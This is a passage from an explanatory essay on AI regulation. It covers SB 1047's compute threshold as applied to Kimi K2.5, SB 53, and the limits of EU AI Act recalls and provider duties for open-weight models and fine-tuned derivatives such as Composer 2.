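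SB 1047 dealt with the other copies by barring developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or an adapted version of it, would cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

The bill would probably not have covered Kimi K2.5. It applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. K2.5 uses 32 billion weights for each token, so by the rule of thumb for training costs,

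$D = \dfrac{10^{26}}{6 \times (32 \times 10^{9})} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{14}$

Moonshot would have had to train it on about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 35 times as many as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. People who hold copies of a faulty model might learn of the fault from an incident report, but they would still have to decide what to do.

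The European Commission can ask a maker to recall a model, but the maker can't enforce a recall on copies it doesn't control. The EU AI Act defines recalling an AI system as any measure that aims to get the system returned, taken out of service or disabled. The maker of an open-weight model could respond by deleting the files from its page and urging users to stop using the model, but many copies would probably keep running.

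Under a rough test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts a model becomes the provider of the new version if its own training used more than a third as much computing as the original model's. Anysphere's training for Composer 2 used about three times as much as the base model's. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Anysphere would therefore have the legal duties for the changes. That is sensible, since Moonshot has no way to change Composer.
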